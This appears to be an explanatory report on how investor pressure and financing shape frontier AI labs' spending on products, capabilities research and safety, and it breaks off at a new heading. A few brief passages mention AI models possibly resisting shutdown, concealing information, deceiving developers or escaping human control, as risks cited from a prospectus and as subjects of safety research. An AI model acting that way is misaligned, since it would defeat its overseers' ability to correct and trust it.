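# How capital market pressure shifts frontier AI labs between product revenue, capabilities research and safety work

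## Who pays for frontier AI labs, and what do they expect back?

A frontier lab is a company, or a division of one, that trains the most capable general AI models. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind; Meta's AI division; and xAI, now part of the rocket company SpaceX. China has several more. Their greatest need is compute, the computing capacity, mostly specialised chips in data centres, that they use to train and run their models. A lab can use compute for inference, which means running a finished model to answer users, and this brings in revenue. It can also use compute for capabilities research, the experiments and training runs meant to make models able to do more, or for safety work, which aims to stop models causing harm. Safety work includes alignment research (getting a model to pursue the aims its developers intend), testing,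 misuse safeguards and security. Labs also divide staff time among these three activities.

Labs spend far more than most companies their age, and much of the money comes from outsiders. Capital market pressure is the influence those outsiders have on a company through the cost of funding, contract terms, votes and the share price. It affects safety work because chips and researchers are scarce. If an investor pushes for faster sales growth, the lab needs more chips for inference, and unless it can buy them, it has to take them from capabilities or safety research, even if the investor never mentions safety.

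### Why the bills arrive before the revenue

Compute is the largest expense. *The finances of AI*, a running set of estimates from the research organisation Epoch AI, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in the whole of 2023. That was more than half of Anthropic's total operating expenses for the quarter, which Nolan (2026) reported as $17.5 billion in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. OpenAI spends more. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 figure, as Epoch AI noted in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, put OpenAI's expected revenue for the same year at roughly $36 billion, which is less than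 its expected compute spending.

Part of the reason is that data centres take years to build and nearly all the money is spent at the start. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt site costs $38 billion up front and then about $0.9 billion a year to operate. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent, but builders facing such costs want a long contract first. In August 2026 OpenAI had an agreement for up to roughly 8 gigawatts at a complex in Pike County, Ohio, where the first 800 megawatts should come online by 2028, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026). Such a contract is a compute commitment, which obliges a lab to pay for capacity in future years whether or not its revenue grows.

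A lab could avoid the risk by renting compute for short periods, but at a higher price. Anthropic disclosed that short-term compute costs it significantly more than compute under multi-year deals, and attributed most of a small third-quarter operating loss to the difference. So a lab pays a premium for extra chips if it underestimates demand, and owes rent on chips it can't use if it overestimates demand.

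The lab also has to train a model before it can sell it, and the price may then fall. Nolan reports that price reductions on new models and contractual discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million of revenue between the second and third quarters. Some models also disappoint customers. OpenAI's sales growth stalled in the autumn of 2026. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that partly blamed the new model's poor reception.

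### Five sources of money

Customers want a model that works now at a price they can afford. Their money is the cheapest funding a lab can get because it gives them no claim on the company's future. It is also the funding a lab can lose fastest, since rival models do similar jobs. Businesses increasingly bring in more revenue than individual subscribers. At OpenAI, business revenue passed consumer revenue for the first time in July 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset* (2026).

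A venture fund collects money from pension funds, endowments and wealthy families, buys shares in private companies, and typically has to hand back the proceeds after about ten years. It charges these companies no interest. Most start-ups in a fund disappoint, so its return depends on selling shares in the few successful ones for many times what it paid. The sale usually comes at or after an initial public offering (IPO), when a company first sells shares on a stock exchange, so venture investors watch growth and the date of the IPO closely. Frontier labs, however, have largely outgrown ordinary venture funds. Rolfes (2026), in *OpenAI*, a note for the data firm PitchBook, counted over $180 billion of capital invested in that company by April.

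Much of the recent money has come from strategic investors, meaning investors that are also suppliers, customers or rivals of the lab. In February 2026 OpenAI announced in *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) that it had raised $110 billion: $50 billion from Amazon, $30 billion from the chipmaker Nvidia and $30 billion from the Japanese investment group SoftBank. It also announced a partnership with Amazon and a supply of Nvidia's inference chips. Amazon and Nvidia can profit from the lab's purchases over the next few years and later from their shares, so they can accept a mediocre return on the shares if the lab buys enough of their computing capacity or chips. Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026) calls the arrangement circular financing. If the lab falters, the supplier loses a customer and an investment together, and it may have little to spare when the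 lab needs help. Strategic investors also negotiate contract terms, which vary widely between deals.

Public shareholders buy shares in a lab or its parent company on a stock exchange. They expect the share price to rise and the company to eventually pay dividends or buy back shares. They can sell on any trading day and receive new financial accounts every quarter. Those accounts also help governments, courts, outside evaluators and the public learn what labs do and constrain it. Anthropic had to publish its spending commitments before its IPO in November 2026, while most of what the public knows about OpenAI's finances comes from leaks.

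A lab inside a large company is funded by its parent's profits. Alphabet funds Google DeepMind, and Meta funds its own lab from advertising income. The parent expects better search, cloud services or advertising tools, and some protection against a rival making its main business obsolete. The parent's managers, rather than outside investors, decide when the lab must deliver, and they answer to the parent's shareholders.

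Lenders finance several of these groups. They want fixed payments on fixed dates and don't earn more if a lab does very well. Much of their money reaches the labs indirectly, through the companies that build data centres for them. 鲍 and 张 reported in *报道：OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元*, for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, that Oracle, which has contracted to build for OpenAI, planned to raise about $40 billion in debt and shares, and that the specialist cloud company CoreWeave relies on debt, customer prepayments and share sales.

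### Four channels of pressure

Capital markets put pressure on AI labs most directly through the price and availability of money. The lower a private company's valuation, the larger the stake it must sell to raise each dollar. Around September 2026, OpenAI wanted $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By the start of December, it was still looking for $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, according to The News International's *OpenAI’s struggles come to the surface* (2026). *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reported that investors disliked the company's opaque accounts and how quickly it was using up cash. AI shares were also falling broadly at the time.

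A financing constraint is a state in which a company cannot raise money for projects it considers worthwhile. A funding shock is a sudden, large fall in the money a company can raise, or a sharp rise in its cost. OpenAI's slow round does not yet look like either. Forlini reports that the company has $130 billion on its balance sheet and expects a cash burn (spending in excess of income) of $45 billion in 2026. But in the July presentation that Stan describes, OpenAI forecast a burn of $278 billion for 2026 to 2030. That leaves about $233 billion to cover after this year, roughly $100 billion more than the company holds. On its own forecasts, OpenAI has to raise more money from investors before the end of the decade.

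Control rights are the contractual or voting power to decide or block what a company does. Companies often separate them from claims on profits. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its public share offering, states that its strategic partners mostly hold non-voting stock, while several other classes of stock carry votes but no share of the profits. An investor can therefore own much of a lab and have little formal say in it, or have a large say while owning little. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a US company legally required to balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose.

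Listed companies are under the most pressure from earnings expectations. Analysts publish forecasts for each quarter, and the share price moves when results differ from them. In October 2026 SpaceX reported AI revenue of $7.56 billion, while analysts had expected $6.47 billion (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*). A lower share price means a company raises less money from each new share it sells, so managers have a reason to favour work that will improve results in the next few quarters. Private labs can also miss forecasts, and other companies' shares can fall when they do. On the day the press reported that OpenAI's sales were about 20% below its internal expectations, CoreWeave's shares fell 12%. Nvidia's fell 8%, though its chief executive had also just been through a difficult Senate hearing.

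Staff also have a stake in a lab's valuation because labs pay them partly in shares. A falling valuation effectively cuts their pay, and good researchers have offers from rival labs. Employees who want to sell their shares have reason to favour an IPO at a high price. Managers therefore have a motive to protect the valuation even without pressure from investors. Staff pressure need not always favour products, because some researchers join a lab for its safety work and could leave if that work shrank.

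### Where each lab gets its money

OpenAI depends mainly on private investors, especially strategic ones. It ended November 2026 with annualised revenue of about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier. Annualised revenue extrapolates sales from a short period, perhaps a month or even a day, to a full year, so it can be well above what a fast-growing company earns in the calendar year. It can also change abruptly. Landymore reports that the figure OpenAI gave investors in September was nearly $20 billion lower than the one it gave the month before. OpenAI's operating loss in the latest quarter was $13.5 billion, and it plans an IPO in 2027.

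Anthropic has moved furthest towards relying on customers and public shareholders for money. Its revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $1.4 billion a year earlier. It held $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and its IPO in November raised a further $81 billion. It has committed to spend about $895.4 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure, which is about thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Earlier estimates were much lower. In April Rolfes put Anthropic's infrastructure obligations at about a twelfth of OpenAI's, which would be under $100 billion. In September Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cited a press count of $517 billion in compute deals. The commitments have grown very fast, or people have counted them in very different ways.

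Google DeepMind and Meta's lab don't report their own revenue or raise their own money, so the useful measure of their funding is their share of the parent company's chips. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 and that DeepMind used slightly under half of Google's share. Meta owned around a tenth of the world's AI compute and used a good part of it to choose posts and advertisements for its users. These tentative estimates suggest that a lab with a rich parent still has to compete for compute with the parent's other businesses, such as cloud services and advertising.

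xAI is an odd case, because some of its money comes from its rivals. SpaceX went public in June 2026, and its AI segment took $16.44 billion of the group's capital spending in the third quarter, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026). The segment's revenue was less than half that, and it included rent from Anthropic and Google for spare computing capacity. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for xAI data centre space, Epoch AI notes, which at the full rate would come to about half the segment's quarterly revenue. Profits from Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet business, cover only a small part of the rest. Analysts expect SpaceX's debt to rise from $50.7 billion in 2025 to $350 billion in 2029.

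China's two listed labs, MiniMax and Z.ai, went public in Hong Kong in January 2026, according to *The Economist*'s *Chinese AI models are popular. But can they make money?* Their sales are much smaller than those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10% of those two companies' combined AI revenue. *Valuation*, an unofficial tracker, valued Z.ai at $64.9 billion in mid-2026, when Anthropic was worth about $965 billion. MiniMax earned 73% of its 2025 revenue abroad and Z.ai only 9.8%, according to Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*. Chinese firms often publish openly downloadable models, a strategy that relies on revenue arriving later. The Bank of Finland's research institute links the industry's weak profits to this strategy in BOFIT's *Weekly Review 34/2026*. Other Chinese labs, such as Alibaba's Qwen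 team, are funded by a parent company's profits, as DeepMind is.

### What OpenAI has promised to spend

Published totals for OpenAI's compute spending range from $600 billion to $1.15 trillion. Rolfes gives the largest, and the others come from Stan and from Hess (2026), in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*.

| Total | Published or prepared | What it counts | Source |
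|---|---|---|---|
| $600 billion | February 2026 | OpenAI's target for compute spending by 2030, as given to investors | Stan |
| $750 billion | July 2026 | OpenAI's raised projection of compute spending by 2030 | Hess |
| $856 billion | July 2026 | Compute and infrastructure together, 2026 to 2030, from a presentation for a computing deal | Stan |
| $1.15 trillion | April 2026 | The headline value of contracts with seven suppliers, whenever the payments fall due | Rolfes |

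The $1.15 trillion figure differs from the others because it adds up contracts, while they forecast spending over a fixed period. It is also the least reliable. The supplier amounts that Rolfes charts add up to about $1.25 trillion. The $100 billion difference equals a later extension to the Amazon contract, so the $1.15 trillion total probably predates that extension. But the list also includes $100 billion for Nvidia, which matches a letter of intent for Nvidia to invest in OpenAI. That planned investment ended as the $30 billion share purchase. The Amazon contract runs for eight years, and the companies have published no payment schedule for Microsoft's $250 billion. Some of the money will therefore fall due after 2030, and some may never fall due.

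Rolfes's arithmetic is wrong, but the underlying worry still holds. OpenAI's contract with Oracle alone requires $60 billion a year from 2027, more than the $53 billion of net revenue that Rolfes expected OpenAI to earn that year. OpenAI has nearly reached that level of sales already, but Oracle is only one supplier. Partners ease the strain by paying part of the cost. Between May and July, OpenAI's projected cash burn to 2030 fell from about $305 billion to $278 billion even as its spending plans grew, which Stan attributes to partners financing much of the construction. In August, Nvidia agreed to back the first phase of the Ohio project with as much as $105 billion.

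### The largest technology companies are running short of spare cash

Nearly every lab has at least one of Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle as its parent, investor or data-centre provider. Until recently, these five companies could pay for their data centres out of operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before it invests anything. Epoch AI fitted growth rates to figures from their filings from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. Operating cash flow was growing by about 23% a year, while capital spending, the cash they pay for property and equipment, was growing by about 70%. On those trends, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Oracle's spending had already exceeded its cash flow, Amazon's was overtaking it in mid-2026, and Microsoft's would be the last to do so, in 2028.

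The exact date is uncertain. It moves between the second and fourth quarters of 2026 depending on the starting point used for the trend, and the method leaves out any extra cash the new data centres might earn. But company results are consistent with the trend. Amazon's free cash flow (operating cash flow minus capital spending) fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year, even though its operating cash flow rose by 30%, according to The Next Web (2026). Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts the capital spending of the big cloud companies at $416 billion in 2025 and $777 billion in 2026, with about $1.1 trillion forecast for 2027.

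All five companies remain profitable, partly because accounting rules spread the cost of a chip over the years it is used, even though the companies pay for it upfront. They can keep building if they raise money elsewhere, and they have begun to. FactSet (2026) describes a shift towards debt, share sales and large leases, and The Decoder reports that Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares and that Amazon sold bonds.

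This changes the protection a rich backer can offer a lab. A company with spare cash can keep funding a lab through a downturn, which makes its support countercyclical. Support that depends on selling bonds and shares is more likely to be procyclical, because lenders and shareholders pull back in bad times. DeepMind and Meta's lab don't have to raise venture capital, but their parent companies now have to raise money from bond investors.

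## How do labs divide their compute and staff?

Outsiders know roughly what frontier labs spend on compute but much less about how they use it. The best figures separate inference from research, but hardly any separate safety work from other research. Most public numbers on safety count people, publications or policies.

### Inference and research

The oldest usable figures are for OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI estimated that the company spent about $5 billion on research compute and about $2 billion on inference that year. The estimate is based on documents that OpenAI gave investors in September 2024, so the last quarter was a forecast. The documents listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute. OpenAI had amortised the research compute, spreading its cost over several years' accounts, so it actually spent more than $1 billion on it in 2024.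 Epoch AI assumed a two-year schedule and doubled the figure to $2 billion, which brought the total with training to $5 billion. A three-year schedule would have brought it to $6 billion.

Research compute here means all compute except what is used to serve users. It includes training runs, experiments and any safety research that needs chips, because the underlying figures don't separate these uses.

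Epoch AI has published a breakdown for 2025 of Anthropic and the Chinese labs MiniMax and Z.ai. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) adds a rough split for OpenAI.

| Lab and period | Research compute | Inference compute | Research share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $8 billion | about $8 billion | about 50% |
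| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

A high research share can simply mean that a lab has few customers. Z.ai earned $27 million in that half-year and spent $312 million.

The two Chinese rows are the most reliable, since they come from the documents the companies had to publish before listing in Hong Kong. The Anthropic row comes from press reports in December 2025 of the company's own projections. Those reports included the cost of training, but Epoch AI calculated the cost of inference from a reported gross margin of 40%. If Anthropic kept 40% of its $4.5 billion revenue after paying to serve customers, serving them cost $2.7 billion. The revenue projection was close to the $4.585 billion in Anthropic's later filing, according to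 Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a firm that researches private companies.

Research seems to have fallen from about three-quarters of OpenAI's compute spending to half in a year, although the amount spent on it rose. Total compute spending grew from $6.8 billion to $16.3 billion, and on these figures about two-thirds of the increase went to inference. This shift could reflect pressure to grow sales or a sudden rise in the product's popularity.

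OpenAI's 2025 accounts give some reason to doubt the even split. They became public through the journalist Ed Zitron, and the *Financial Times* verified them, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by capefearadvisors. TechSpot reported that OpenAI spent $19.18 billion on research and development, $7.5 billion on delivering the product (cost of revenue) and $5.73 billion on sales and marketing. Of the research and development money, $10.59 billion went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of compute. If the Microsoft payments were all for compute, research took about 65% of the year's compute bill, and most of the extra money since 2024 went to research. But Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts OpenAI's research compute from all suppliers at only about $8 billion, so some of the payments may have been for other things, and the even split could still be right.

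The explorer also gives estimates of each lab's computing fleet at the end of 2025, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. OpenAI had about 1.7 million, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's lab 1.0 million and xAI 0.6 million. The ranges are wide, with DeepMind's running from 1.0 to 2.5 million. OpenAI disclosed how much power its chips draw, while the figure for Anthropic rests mainly on a memo in which OpenAI described its rival to investors. For DeepMind and Meta, Epoch AI had to guess how much of the parent company's fleet the lab used, and it calls its guess for Meta "vibe-sy". It also suggests that DeepMind used roughly a million chips for research, more than half of the lab's total, but treats this as weak evidence.

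Epoch AI discloses that it does paid work for several AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and says that the companies don't review its analyses.

### Most research compute goes on experiments

The final training runs that produce released models account for a small part of labs' research compute spending. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that these runs made up 9.6% of that spending at OpenAI in 2024, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai.

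The rest goes to finding out what to train. A lab tries an idea on a small model, then on larger ones, and drops most ideas before they reach full size. It also uses existing models to generate training data and trains models that it never releases. A lab at the frontier has to do more of this than a follower, which can learn from published papers, rumours and the leader's products. Denain and Wu therefore expected followers to spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits that prediction and Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

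Labs rarely publish the cost of a final run, so Denain and Wu calculated it for the Chinese models from the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that the training needed:

cost = FLOP ÷ (chip's peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The estimates assume a utilisation (the fraction of a chip's peak speed that the lab achieves) of 15% to 35% for the main stage of training, and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. Either assumption alone can change the result by a factor of two. MiniMax's figure also depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo. Without it, the company's share falls to about 12%, which is probably too low because the total still includes spending on Hailuo's experiments.

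For OpenAI's GPT-4.5, Epoch AI instead multiplied the number of chips by the length of the run and the rental price. The low end of each range (40,000 chips for 90 days at $1.50 an hour) gives about $130 million, and the high end (100,000 chips for 165 days at $3 an hour) gives about $1.2 billion. Even the high estimate would be less than a quarter of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research compute in the year.

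Many small projects share most of a lab's research compute. Safety researchers who need chips compete for it with everyone else who wants to run experiments.

### What the accounts hide

Accounting rules sort a company's costs into categories that don't match the division between products, capabilities research and safety. OpenAI's cost of revenue, for example, probably leaves out much of its inference spending. In *Can AI companies become profitable?*, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) used press reports to estimate that OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion serving paying users in 2025 and about $4 billion serving free ones. They suspect that OpenAI books the second amount under sales and marketing, since free use is its main form of advertising. They base this on two reports with very different figures for the company's 2024 marketing costs, and on how fast the higher figure then grew.

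Staff costs are even harder to divide than compute. OpenAI grew from about 3,000 employees in mid-2025 to 4,000 at the end of the year, and awarded them $6 billion in shares over the year. Sevilla and colleagues had to assume that 40% of staff pay went on running existing models, because that was roughly the share of compute that went on inference. They say they are unsure of this assumption.

A stock market listing doesn't necessarily reveal how a lab divides its compute. Denain and Wu wrote in March 2026 that listing documents had been their best source, and they looked forward to more from OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic. Anthropic's filing is detailed, but it reports compute and infrastructure as a single line covering both serving customers and other uses. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, puts the compute that the company rented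 at short notice in the third quarter at $5.0 billion. Shareholders can't see whether customers or researchers used it. Two much smaller Chinese companies disclosed more about this split.

Alphabet's accounts are vaguer. Most of DeepMind's research cost appears to be included in "Alphabet-level activities", which came to $16.76 billion in 2025 and also included some legal, personnel and philanthropic costs.

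In none of these expense lines does safety work appear separately. At OpenAI it would mostly fall under research and development, alongside capabilities research.

### How many people work on safety

The most quoted estimate of safety staffing at the leading labs comes from the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson, who called it rough (*Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, 2026). According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's short summary of the column, about 373 of the more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI worked full-time on safety, or 3.4%. OpenAI accounted for about 200 of them and xAI for two or three, which leaves around 170 for DeepMind and Anthropic together. Mentat points out that the count has no stated definition of safety work.

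*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* gives far lower numbers. It counts 604 full-time technical safety researchers across companies, universities and non-profits, including 30 at DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. OpenAI had 4,000 employees at the end of 2025, so 15 people are about 0.4% of its staff and Olson's 200 are 5%. OpenAI may have hired some safety staff between the two counts, but it is hard to believe that it hired 185. The two estimates must cover different jobs.

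*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) compares labs by their publications, which doesn't require knowing who works where. According to its LessWrong version, the method was to collect the titles and dates of each lab's research and have a Google language model judge from each title whether the piece was about safety. This is easy to repeat, but a title is limited evidence of what a piece contains. DeepMind's list is also an index of papers, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's consist of posts the companies chose to put on their websites. The analysis treats only DeepMind's share as a reasonable guide to how researchers spend their time. Even with better classification, publication counts will tend to overstate safety's share of the work, because labs have commercial reasons to keep capabilities research secret and publicity reasons to publish safety research.

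### Product-facing safety work and long-term safety research

The gap between 15 and 200 makes more sense if we separate two kinds of safety work. Product-facing safety work protects the product the lab sells now, and a lab that stopped it would fairly soon lose customers or face lawsuits and bad publicity. Long-term safety research studies dangers from models more capable than today's, and no customer pays for it. A rough way to tell them apart is to ask whether sales would fall over the next few quarters if the work stopped for a year.

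The line between safety and product work can be blurry, as when labs train models to follow instructions. In one common method, people compare pairs of a model's answers, and the lab trains the model to give the kind they prefer. Safety researchers developed much of this work because they wanted models to do what people intend, but it also makes chatbots pleasant enough that people will pay for them. A lab could reasonably count the engineers who do it as either safety or product staff.

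Work against misuse also protects the product, though it can cost money directly. Sacra reports Anthropic's estimate that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Some of these customers will have broken only commercial rules, but enforcing the safety rules still means turning away paying customers. Stronger safeguards can also delay a release. A sales team might want less of this work in a given quarter, even though a serious incident would hurt sales far more.

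The other end of the range includes research on whether a model might deceive its developers, or on how people could supervise a system that understands a task better than they do. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that its models may resist being shut down or conceal information, and that the liabilities from a catastrophe could exceed its insurance. Even so, if Anthropic stopped this research tomorrow, its revenue next quarter would probably be the same.

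Some projects are both product and safety work. Companies that let AI agents act on their computer systems will pay for tools to monitor them. Researchers worried about a future model escaping human control want much the same tools, tested under harsher conditions. Financial pressure is likely to favour the part of this work that customers ask for, so the number of safety staff could stay level while their work shifted towards the product.

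Olson's count probably includes a good deal of product-facing work, while the count of technical researchers leans towards long-term work. Neither count measures how much compute these people get.

### Safety compute and safety grades

Compute matters as much as headcount, since many safety experiments need large models. The best-known public number is OpenAI's 2023 promise to give 20% of the compute it had secured to a long-term safety team, but that doesn't show how much the team received. Even a measured share can mislead when total compute is growing quickly. Anthropic's compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. At that rate, safety researchers' share could halve and they would still have twice as much compute as the year before.

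*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a 2026 Anthropic post, gives a snapshot of the company's compute allocation, the closest thing to an official figure on how a lab uses its chips. Anthropic presents the allocation as a measure of the resources behind more capable models. The post also reports how much AI research the company's own AI systems do and how well staff oversee its agents. Anthropic chose the categories and did the counting itself, and the snapshot covers only one period. The company plans to bring in outside evaluators from several organisations to monitor these numbers, with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. Their monitoring would make the figures much more useful, particularly if they could also check what the company counts as safety.

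Other outside bodies grade what labs do about safety but don't measure the resources they devote to it. In December 2025, the *AI Safety Index* (2025) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and five other companies a D or D-. Reviewers judged matters such as risk assessments, published safety frameworks and protection for whistleblowers, all of which a lab can improve with a small policy team and no extra chips. The index ranked xAI fourth of the eight companies, about three months before Olson found two or three people working on safety there. In the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), xAI fell to seventh, and xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral all received failing grades.

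## What would a lab short of cash cut first, in theory?

Outsiders can't see how a lab's safety budget changes with the cost of capital, but economic theory can suggest what to look for. The small model below is this report's own illustration, and its weights are round numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, not estimates.

### Dividing 100 units of compute

Suppose a lab has a budget of B units of compute to divide between products (p), capabilities research (c) and safety work (s). It chooses the split that gives the highest total of

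(1 + λ) × 0.30 × ln p + 0.60 × ln c + 0.10 × ln s

The weights 0.30, 0.60 and 0.10 show how much the lab's managers value each use. The natural logarithm, ln, gives every use diminishing returns, so going from 10 units to 20 adds as much value as going from 20 to 40. λ (lambda) is the extra value of a dollar today, and it is zero when the lab can easily raise money. When λ is 1, a dollar of revenue now is worth two, because it pays for something the lab could not otherwise afford. Only products bring in cash soon, so λ raises only their weight.

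The lab has found the best split when one more unit of compute would be worth the same in all three uses. With logarithms, that happens when each use gets compute in proportion to its weight. For safety:

s = B × 0.10 ÷ [(1 + λ) × 0.30 + 0.60 + 0.10]

In normal times the weights sum to 1, and a budget of 100 splits 30/60/10. If λ rises to 1 and the budget falls to 80, the weights sum to 1.30 and safety gets 80 × 0.10 ÷ 1.30, or about 6.

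| Case | Budget | Products | Capabilities | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal times | 100 | 30 | 60 | 10 |
| Cash squeeze (λ = 1) | 80 | 37 | 37 | 6 |
| Demand doubles the product weight, compute stays the same | 100 | 46 | 46 | 8 |
| Demand doubles the product weight, compute grows | 130 | 60 | 60 | 10 |
| Lab bears more of the harm it might cause (safety weight 0.30) | 100 | 25 | 50 | 25 |

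In the squeeze, the lab cuts compute for safety and capabilities by 38% each and gives products more than before, despite having less in total. The smaller budget alone would cut safety from 10 units to 8, and the need for cash lowers it further to 6. However, a λ of 1 is severe. With a λ of 0.2 and an unchanged budget, safety would lose less than one unit.

Safety also gets less compute when business is good. Doubling the product weight has the same effect on the split as setting λ to 1, so a lab with plenty of money but too few chips divides its compute like one that needs cash. It has to expand its compute by 30% to get safety back to 10. In late 2026, Anthropic looked more like this lab than the one short of cash. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculated that the company had used only about $10 billion of the $141 billion it had raised, while the company said in its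 filing that demand for compute had historically exceeded capacity.

A funding shock might arrive together with a slump in demand for AI. If the product weight halved while λ rose to 1, the two changes would cancel out, and a budget of 80 would split 24/48/8. A lab that lost customers but still had ample cash would do more research of both kinds. This is the reasoning behind the theory that firms give up the least revenue by doing research during a recession.

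The change in the last row of the table has the largest effect on safety. A lab normally counts only the losses from a disaster that would fall on itself. If courts, insurers or its own principles made it count more of them, raising its safety weight to 0.30, safety would get 25 units, a third of all research compute. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) notes that this is also the minimum share of AI research budgets that Bengio and colleagues called for in 2024. A public benefit corporation's legal duty might push in this direction, but Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) doesn't put a number on any of the interests the company must balance.

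### How much depends on the assumptions

In the first four rows, safety gets one unit for every six that go to capabilities. The model's logarithm guarantees that ratio, so the model isn't evidence for it. If the value of safety work instead followed a square-root curve, which flattens more slowly, and the normal split were still 30/60/10, the same squeeze would give about 38/38/4. If the first units of safety compute were close to essential and later ones added little (a curve based on −1/s), it would give 36/36/8. So a squeezed lab cuts safety much less if its managers see it as a basic necessity than if they see it as useful work that can wait.

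The illustration also starts with a generous share for safety, 14% of research compute. Gan, an economist who built the closest published model, gives safety 5% of all compute, capabilities 50% and customers 45%. He also reports Anthropic's estimate that about 6% of its research compute went to safety, based on best-effort labels for a single week in 2026. A smaller weight for safety would shrink the numbers in the safety column without changing the pattern.

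Using fewer chips for safety also doesn't always make a model more dangerous, because a lab short of cash builds weaker models too. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled labs that buy compute and split it between safety and performance. In their equations, the odds of avoiding a disaster depend on α, how strongly safety responds to safety compute; β, how strongly performance responds to its own compute; and θ, how much harder it is to make a stronger model safe. For identical labs, more expensive compute makes a disaster less likely only if θ is greater than α/β.

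If α and β are both 0.5, the threshold is 1. A 38% cut to both kinds of research then lowers the lab's odds of avoiding disaster by about 11% if θ is 0.5, and raises them by about 27% if θ is 2. Researchers know too little about how safety improves with compute to say which value is closer to the truth. People who believe that alignment gets much harder as models improve have the most reason to expect a chip shortage to do some good.

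### Work that is hard to measure

The model assumes that managers can see what each kind of work is worth. Revenue is easy to count, and benchmark scores give a rough idea of an AI model's abilities. But it is much harder to tell how much a year of alignment research reduced the risk of disaster.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied what happens when an employer can measure only part of a job. Their main example is paying teachers according to test scores. Teachers then spend more time on the basic skills in the test and less on curiosity, creative thinking and writing. If risk isn't an issue, the best reward for the measured work is

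value of the measured work − value of the unmeasured work × amount of it displaced

Suppose an extra hour of test preparation is worth 10, an hour of other teaching is worth 8, and each hour of preparation displaces half an hour of other teaching. The school should then pay a bonus of 6, which is 10 minus half of 8. If other teaching were worth 25, the bonus would be negative. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a flat wage is best in the extreme case where the unmeasured work is essential and a worker can switch freely between tasks, because any bonus would draw all the worker's effort to the measured task.

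Investors who press a lab for revenue are in effect offering it a bonus for work whose results can be measured. This pressure grows when money is short, and the lab shifts attention from long-term safety research to sales and benchmark scores. Safety research would then lose more than capabilities research, a difference the simple model doesn't predict.

As a remedy, Holmstrom and Milgrom show that an employer does better to put the easily measured tasks in one job, with strong incentives, and the rest in another, with weak ones. A lab that gives its long-term safety team a fixed budget and doesn't judge it on sales is following that advice. But the theory assumes that the employer wants the unmeasured work done, and an investor who cares only about returns may not. More favorably for safety work, the theory also assumes that people do some work without extra pay because they like it, which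 fits many safety researchers.

### Fixed bills and owners with little to lose

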